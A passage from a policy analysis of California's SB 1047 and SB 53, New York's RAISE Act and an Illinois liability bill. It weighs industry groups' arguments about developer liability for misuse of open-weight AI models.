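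A week later, Wiener replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care and dropped the new regulator, leaving the thresholds to an existing state agency. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), no longer defined open-source models. Wiener argued that the amended bill reflected the open-source community's concerns, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) gave the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning as an example. But after the bill passed, Mozilla asked Newsom in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) to consider the "serious harm" the bill might do to open source and to look for alternatives.

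The August letter makes the argument about control more credible because its signatories wanted regulation and knew how people release and modify open models. A general dislike of rules therefore can't explain their objections. Like Answer.AI, they compared a model to a word processor, which someone could use to write a ransom note. A ransom note is not comparable to a critical harm, but their narrower complaint about modified copies was sound. A developer can hardly name sufficient tests for copies that other people have not made yet, and the Assembly committee's analysts had similar doubts.

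The letter is weaker evidence that developers would stop releasing weights. The signatories didn't name any developer that planned to stop or estimate how many would. They also had an interest in the outcome, since Hugging Face needs other people's models to host.

Mozilla's August letter also offers little support for Chamber of Progress's remedy. Mozilla and its co-signatories called responsible AI "a shared responsibility" and wanted to divide the duties according to each party's ability to cause or prevent harm. That approach would have rewritten the developer's duties, whereas the case Chamber of Progress made in its joint veto letter with NetChoice and others was for removing them. They called the harms in SB 1047 "entirely theoretical" and argued that legislation could deal with any misuse by holding "bad actors directly responsible".

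### What has changed since 2024

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he chose Li to help lead a group of experts that would propose new safeguards. Fortune (2024) reported the appointment and mentioned her company and her opposition to the bill. The group became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. In a press release about the group's report, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to write the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law.

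Li's role in the group is consistent with her statement that she objected to SB 1047 and not to regulation in general. It does not show that she endorsed SB 53, which Chamber of Progress opposed. The press release also cited "concerning capability jumps across threat categories" in AI companies' own reporting. These jumps don't show that anyone has used the models to cause harm, but they are evidence of what models can do and make the risks harder to dismiss as entirely theoretical.

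Meta's release policy has also changed. On 8 April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark, a closed model. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called the launch a pivot from Meta's open-source strategy. VentureBeat reported that Llama 4 had met with mixed reviews in 2025 and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then overhauled the company's AI operations. Zuckerberg said that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

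Meta kept the weights of a major model private even though SB 1047 never became law. Its 2024 warning could still be right, because liability could have been an additional reason to withhold weights. A smaller liability risk could also persuade a developer to stop releasing weights if it gains less from doing so. But researchers and startups can evidently lose access to new models for purely commercial reasons, so a fall in open releases after a liability law passes would not by itself show that the law caused it.

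By July 2026, many of these critics had signed the same public letter supporting open weights. Microsoft published the letter, and Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face signed it, as did Nvidia and OpenAI. The signatories, which included no universities, argued that open weights let universities build on advanced models without training their own, and let outside researchers find flaws and develop safeguards. They asked policymakers to give researchers and startups more computing power and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools.

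The signatories opposed banning open weights and wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but did not mention developers' liability for misuse. A person could agree with the whole letter and still think a careless developer should be liable for a catastrophe. It is unclear whether Chamber of Progress, which did not sign, has commented on the letter.

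## New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53: the argument against later bills

Chamber of Progress opposed two more frontier-model bills in 2025, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. SB 53 only requires large developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. The group's opposition to this narrower bill gives some idea of how much its objections depended on liability for misuse.

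### The May 2025 letter

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblyman Alex Bores introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025. Chamber of Progress was listed first among the nine signatories of R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a letter of 12 May to legislative leaders. The signatories objected that the bill would hold developers responsible for third parties' misuse of AI tools, "even when those tools are applications built atop the developer's original model". They thought nobody could foresee every misuse of a general-purpose model, and compared the bill to "holding a car manufacturer responsible for every accident on the road". They did not mention open-source or open-weight models.

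The Assembly first amended its version on 16 May, according to the legislative tracker Plural Policy, so the signatories were writing about the original text. That text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for frontier models. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted with limited human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Harm inflicted by someone else counted against the developer only if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely". Nearly all misuse fell outside those limits, so comparing the bill to liability for every accident on the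 road was a large exaggeration.

The bill also did not require developers to compensate victims. The Attorney General could ask a court for a penalty or an order if a developer broke one of its duties. The most demanding duties were to put appropriate safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm and not to deploy a model that would create such a risk. A developer could break either duty before anyone was harmed. If a stranger later used the model to cause a catastrophe, that would be evidence that the release had been unreasonable, but not a violation in itself.

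The signatories' argument about foresight was stronger. The "substantially easier" test applied whether or not the developer could have foreseen or prevented the harm. Developers also had to describe how they tested whether others could cause a catastrophe by misusing the model, modifying it or combining it with other software. This required them to anticipate what other people would do, though only for the gravest harms. A court could still have found that an unforeseeable risk was not "unreasonable".

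Some of the letter's other claims do not match the bill's text. The signatories warned that the bill might require official approval before a model's release, but it contained no approval process. They also said it tied fines to computing costs and headcount. It did tie fines to computing costs, but only the penalty for retaliating against whistleblowers depended on the number of employees.

Gounardes also compared AI to cars. National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025) quotes him asking whether parents would let a child ride in a car without seatbelts or airbags. This comparison is closer to what the bill did, since it mostly required precautions before release. But it works less well for open weights, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

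The signatories also complained that the bill exempted EmpireAI, a project to support AI research at New York's universities. They asked why any models should be exempt if models are inherently dangerous. The bill did not name EmpireAI, but it exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. The objection has some force, since dangerous weights are equally dangerous whoever publishes them. But legislators may have thought universities unlikely to build such models soon, and exempting them does not show that rules for the largest companies are unnecessary.

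The complaint is also hard to reconcile with the claim that these bills threaten academic research. Gounardes and Bores had exempted academic researchers from the bill's duties, and the signatories, who said they supported EmpireAI, used this exemption as an argument against the bill. They could have argued that academics would still lose out if companies stopped publishing models, but they did not.

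### The text that passed in June

New York's legislature passed a much-amended RAISE Act in June. The table compares the two versions of the bill with SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September.

| | RAISE Act as introduced, March 2025 | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm inflicted by another person | Counts if the developer made it substantially easier or more likely | Counts only if the developer was a substantial factor, the conduct was foreseeable and reasonable measures could have prevented or reduced the harm | No such rule |
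| Models with an unreasonable risk | Developer may not deploy them | Developer may not deploy them | No ban, but large developers must follow their own published framework |
| University research | Exempt | Exempt | No general exemption |
| Maximum penalty | 5% of computing costs, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation |
| Who may sue | Attorney General, and employees over retaliation | Attorney General only | Attorney General for penalties |
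| Independent audit | Every year | None | None |

The June version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) addressed much of the May letter. Another person's conduct now had to be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of what the developer did. Victims could not sue under the act, and a developer could argue in its defence that someone else was responsible. Penalties fell for developers that had spent more than $200 million on computing power for frontier models and rose for those that had spent less.

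In the earlier example, a stranger spends $2 million fine-tuning an open-weight model and uses it to do $600 million of damage to a power grid. That damage would fall short of the RAISE Act's $1 billion threshold. If the damage were $1.2 billion and the model acted on its own, the only question under the original text would be whether the release had made the attack substantially easier or more likely. Under the June text, it would also matter whether the developer should have expected such an attack and could reasonably have prevented it.

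That last question matters most for open weights. The June text mentions prevention through "alternative design, or security measures, or safety protocols". For an open-weight model, the most reliable measure would be keeping the weights private. If a court accepted this as a reasonable alternative, the new test would protect a company that sells access through its own servers much better than one that gives its weights away.

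The AI Alliance (2025), a group representing open-source developers, made the full open-source argument against the RAISE Act in a statement of 10 June. It objected that the bill would require developers to forecast an indefinite range of uses, and that the concepts of foreseeable and preventable harm were untested. It predicted that leading developers would restrict open releases, that startups would lose access to free models, and that the bill would amount to a "de facto ban" on large open models in New York.

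The AI Alliance was right that nobody knew how courts would apply the test. It wrongly suggested that developers would be liable for scenarios they could not prevent, since the June text excluded harm caused by others that reasonable measures could not have prevented or reduced. The group also worried about companies that build on frontier models. The bill treated some smaller models as frontier models if a developer had trained them to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation. But a startup that spent $6 million on such a model would not have been a "large developer" unless its total spending on frontier models exceeded $100 million.

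Chamber of Progress focused on startups. It said passing the bill would amount to "an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups, according to National Law Review. The same article presented the argument that misuse liability would discourage the freely available models that researchers and startups need, but did not attribute that argument to Chamber of Progress.

The eviction metaphor describes the New York bill poorly. Few startups spend $100 million on computing power for frontier models, and those that do could not have escaped the bill by moving. The June text applied to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, so it would still have covered a company that moved to New Jersey and kept its New York customers. A developer could have withdrawn its models from the state, as the AI Alliance warned, but that would have harmed New York's users more than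 its developers.

In a later letter, Chamber of Progress asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill because it lacked "a clear policy rationale", according to *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. In the passage quoted there, the group also denied that the bill had a concrete public benefit or that there was any urgency to act. All of these objections could apply to a bill that imposed no liability.

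### What Hochul signed

Hochul signed the June text on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators had agreed to change it. Her signing memo, quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's commentary *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, listed requirements to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. It also said that if an unaffiliated third party has modified a model, the developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows. This provision accepts the open-source argument's premise that developers lose track of their models after release.

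On 6 January 2026, legislators introduced a bill to carry out the agreement. The bill, published on the New York State Senate's website, repeals and replaces the whole June text. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine described the new version as largely aligned with SB 53, which has neither a ban on deployment nor a test for harm by third parties. The negotiated fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the June figures. The firm expected the law to take effect on 1 January 2027.

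The new bill's statement of purpose still mentions developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. A victim's lawyer might quote that in a negligence case under existing law, but such a statement does not usually create a duty by itself.

### SB 53 and the "chilling signal"

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final bill, these large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.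 Under SB 53, the state can penalise a large developer for failing to publish or report, making false statements, or breaking its own framework, but not merely because somebody misused its model.

Chamber of Progress still urged Newsom to veto the bill, according to Lima-Strong (2025) in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*. Robert Singleton, the group's senior director for California, warned of a "chilling signal to the next generation of entrepreneurs", according to the agency Winsome Marketing's blog. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *With SB 53 California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* that the group also complained of "sweeping restrictions".

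The companies that SB 53 would cover were less hostile. Anthropic supported the bill, Meta called the new law "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was pleased with the path California had taken. Meta's reaction is the most relevant to the debate over open weights, because Meta had warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would lead to fewer open releases.

Chamber of Progress gave its reasons in a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted at length in July 2025. The group called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and feared that companies might face "liability or investigation" over what a model might enable rather than what it had done. It thought this uncertainty would undermine research and drive development out of California. It also objected that planning for "every conceivable misuse scenario" would be a heavy burden for startups, and argued that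 detailed reports could give away business secrets and show attackers where a model was weak.

The worry about attackers was reasonable, and legislators reduced it in September by asking for summaries and a less detailed framework. The worry about startups was weaker even in July, because the bill already applied only to developers using at least 10²⁶ operations. Chamber of Progress also criticised a $100 million threshold for computing costs, but the committee's description of the July bill contains no such threshold, so the objection was probably left over from an earlier draft.

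The quoted passages do not mention open-source or open-weight models. The California Chamber of Commerce, which is separate from Chamber of Progress, raised that issue in a joint letter with other trade groups. They argued that developers cannot report incidents in systems they do not control, and asked for a clear statement that developers are not responsible for other people's fine-tuning. They were still asking for that statement in September. The duty to report begins only when a developer discovers an incident, which helps a developer that has lost track of its model. But a developer that learns from the news about an attack with a modified copy may not know whether it has to report the attack.

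### Was liability ever the main objection?

Chamber of Progress opposed a bill without misuse liability, which suggests that liability was never its main objection. It complained about "every conceivable harm" in 2024 and "every conceivable misuse scenario" in 2025, although the 2024 bill restricted which models developers could release and the 2025 bill mainly required them to publish documents. Kovacevich's own op-ed against Virginia's bill was about compliance costs. A group that keeps opposing bills on changing grounds may simply dislike regulating developers and raise whatever objections each bill allows.

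But disclosure also has drawbacks, and a critic can consistently oppose two bills for different reasons. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that industry complaints had moved from liability to paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws as the bills changed. Transformer also pointed out that published safety policies could later help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. If a company promises a test in its framework and then skips it, a future plaintiff can use that as evidence. A disclosure law can therefore increase a company's risk under existing negligence law without creating new liability.

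Chamber of Progress wrote that transparency reports would raise "legal and reputational risks". Its record is broadly consistent with opposition to both liability and disclosure, and its SB 53 letter doesn't show which it objects to more. The letter does show that the group could oppose a frontier AI bill without the open-source argument.

The difference between the two kinds of cost matters more for open weights than for the group's motives. In the earlier example, full liability stopped any release whose expected harm exceeded the developer's $20 million gain. A disclosure duty would stop a release only if complying cost at least $20 million, no matter how dangerous the model was. SB 53 also requires mostly the same documents whether a developer publishes the weights or sells access through its servers, so it gives developers little reason to prefer one to the other.

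### Open releases since these laws

For the same reason, releases since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 provide little evidence about the effects of misuse liability. If developers keep publishing weights under SB 53, that shows they can accept disclosure rules, but not that they would still publish if a court could make them pay for a stranger's attack. SB 53 is also a poor explanation for Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark's weights private, since publishing them would have added little to the company's disclosure duties.

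The AI Alliance's prediction of a de facto ban was about the June text of the RAISE Act. Legislators agreed to replace that text before it took effect, so releases in 2026 cannot show whether the prediction was right either.

Even if a state did adopt misuse liability, comparing releases there with releases elsewhere would not reliably show the law's effect. People in every state can download published weights, so the strictest state's law may affect a developer's decision about the whole country. The comparison would then show no difference, even if the law had stopped many releases. Developers' own decisions would be better evidence, such as a planned release that a company cancelled after its lawyers or insurers assessed a particular liability rule, though the company might exaggerate the law's part in its decision.

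### The Illinois proposal to limit liability

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers from lawsuits over critical harms if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). It defines critical harms much as the RAISE Act did, and covers models trained with more than $100 million of computing power. OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026, saying it focused on serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The bill would lapse if Congress passed an overlapping law.

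Recklessness is harder to prove than a lack of reasonable care, because a reckless developer typically knows of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway. Suppose the developer in the power grid example never tested whether cheap fine-tuning would make its model dangerous. A court could find that careless, but under SB 3444 the developer might owe nothing. If it had run the test, found the danger and published the weights anyway, it could lose the protection. The bill could therefore reward developers for not testing thoroughly, unless its reporting requirements are strict enough to make them do so.

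The bill has obvious appeal for supporters of the open-source argument because it would remove most of the liability that supposedly stops large developers from publishing their weights. But it would also remove that liability for closed models, whose developers can still monitor and block users. And it would leave out the developers for whom supporters most often ask for sympathy. A university lab or volunteer group that trains a $5 million model would remain subject to ordinary negligence law, while a company that spent $500 million could qualify for protection.

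Tech Newsday reported no position on the bill from Kovacevich or Chamber of Progress. The bill matches the group's view that the law should pursue those who misuse AI instead of those who develop it. But developers would have to publish the kind of safety reports that the group opposed in SB 53, so the group's position on the bill would help show whether it objects more to liability or to disclosure.
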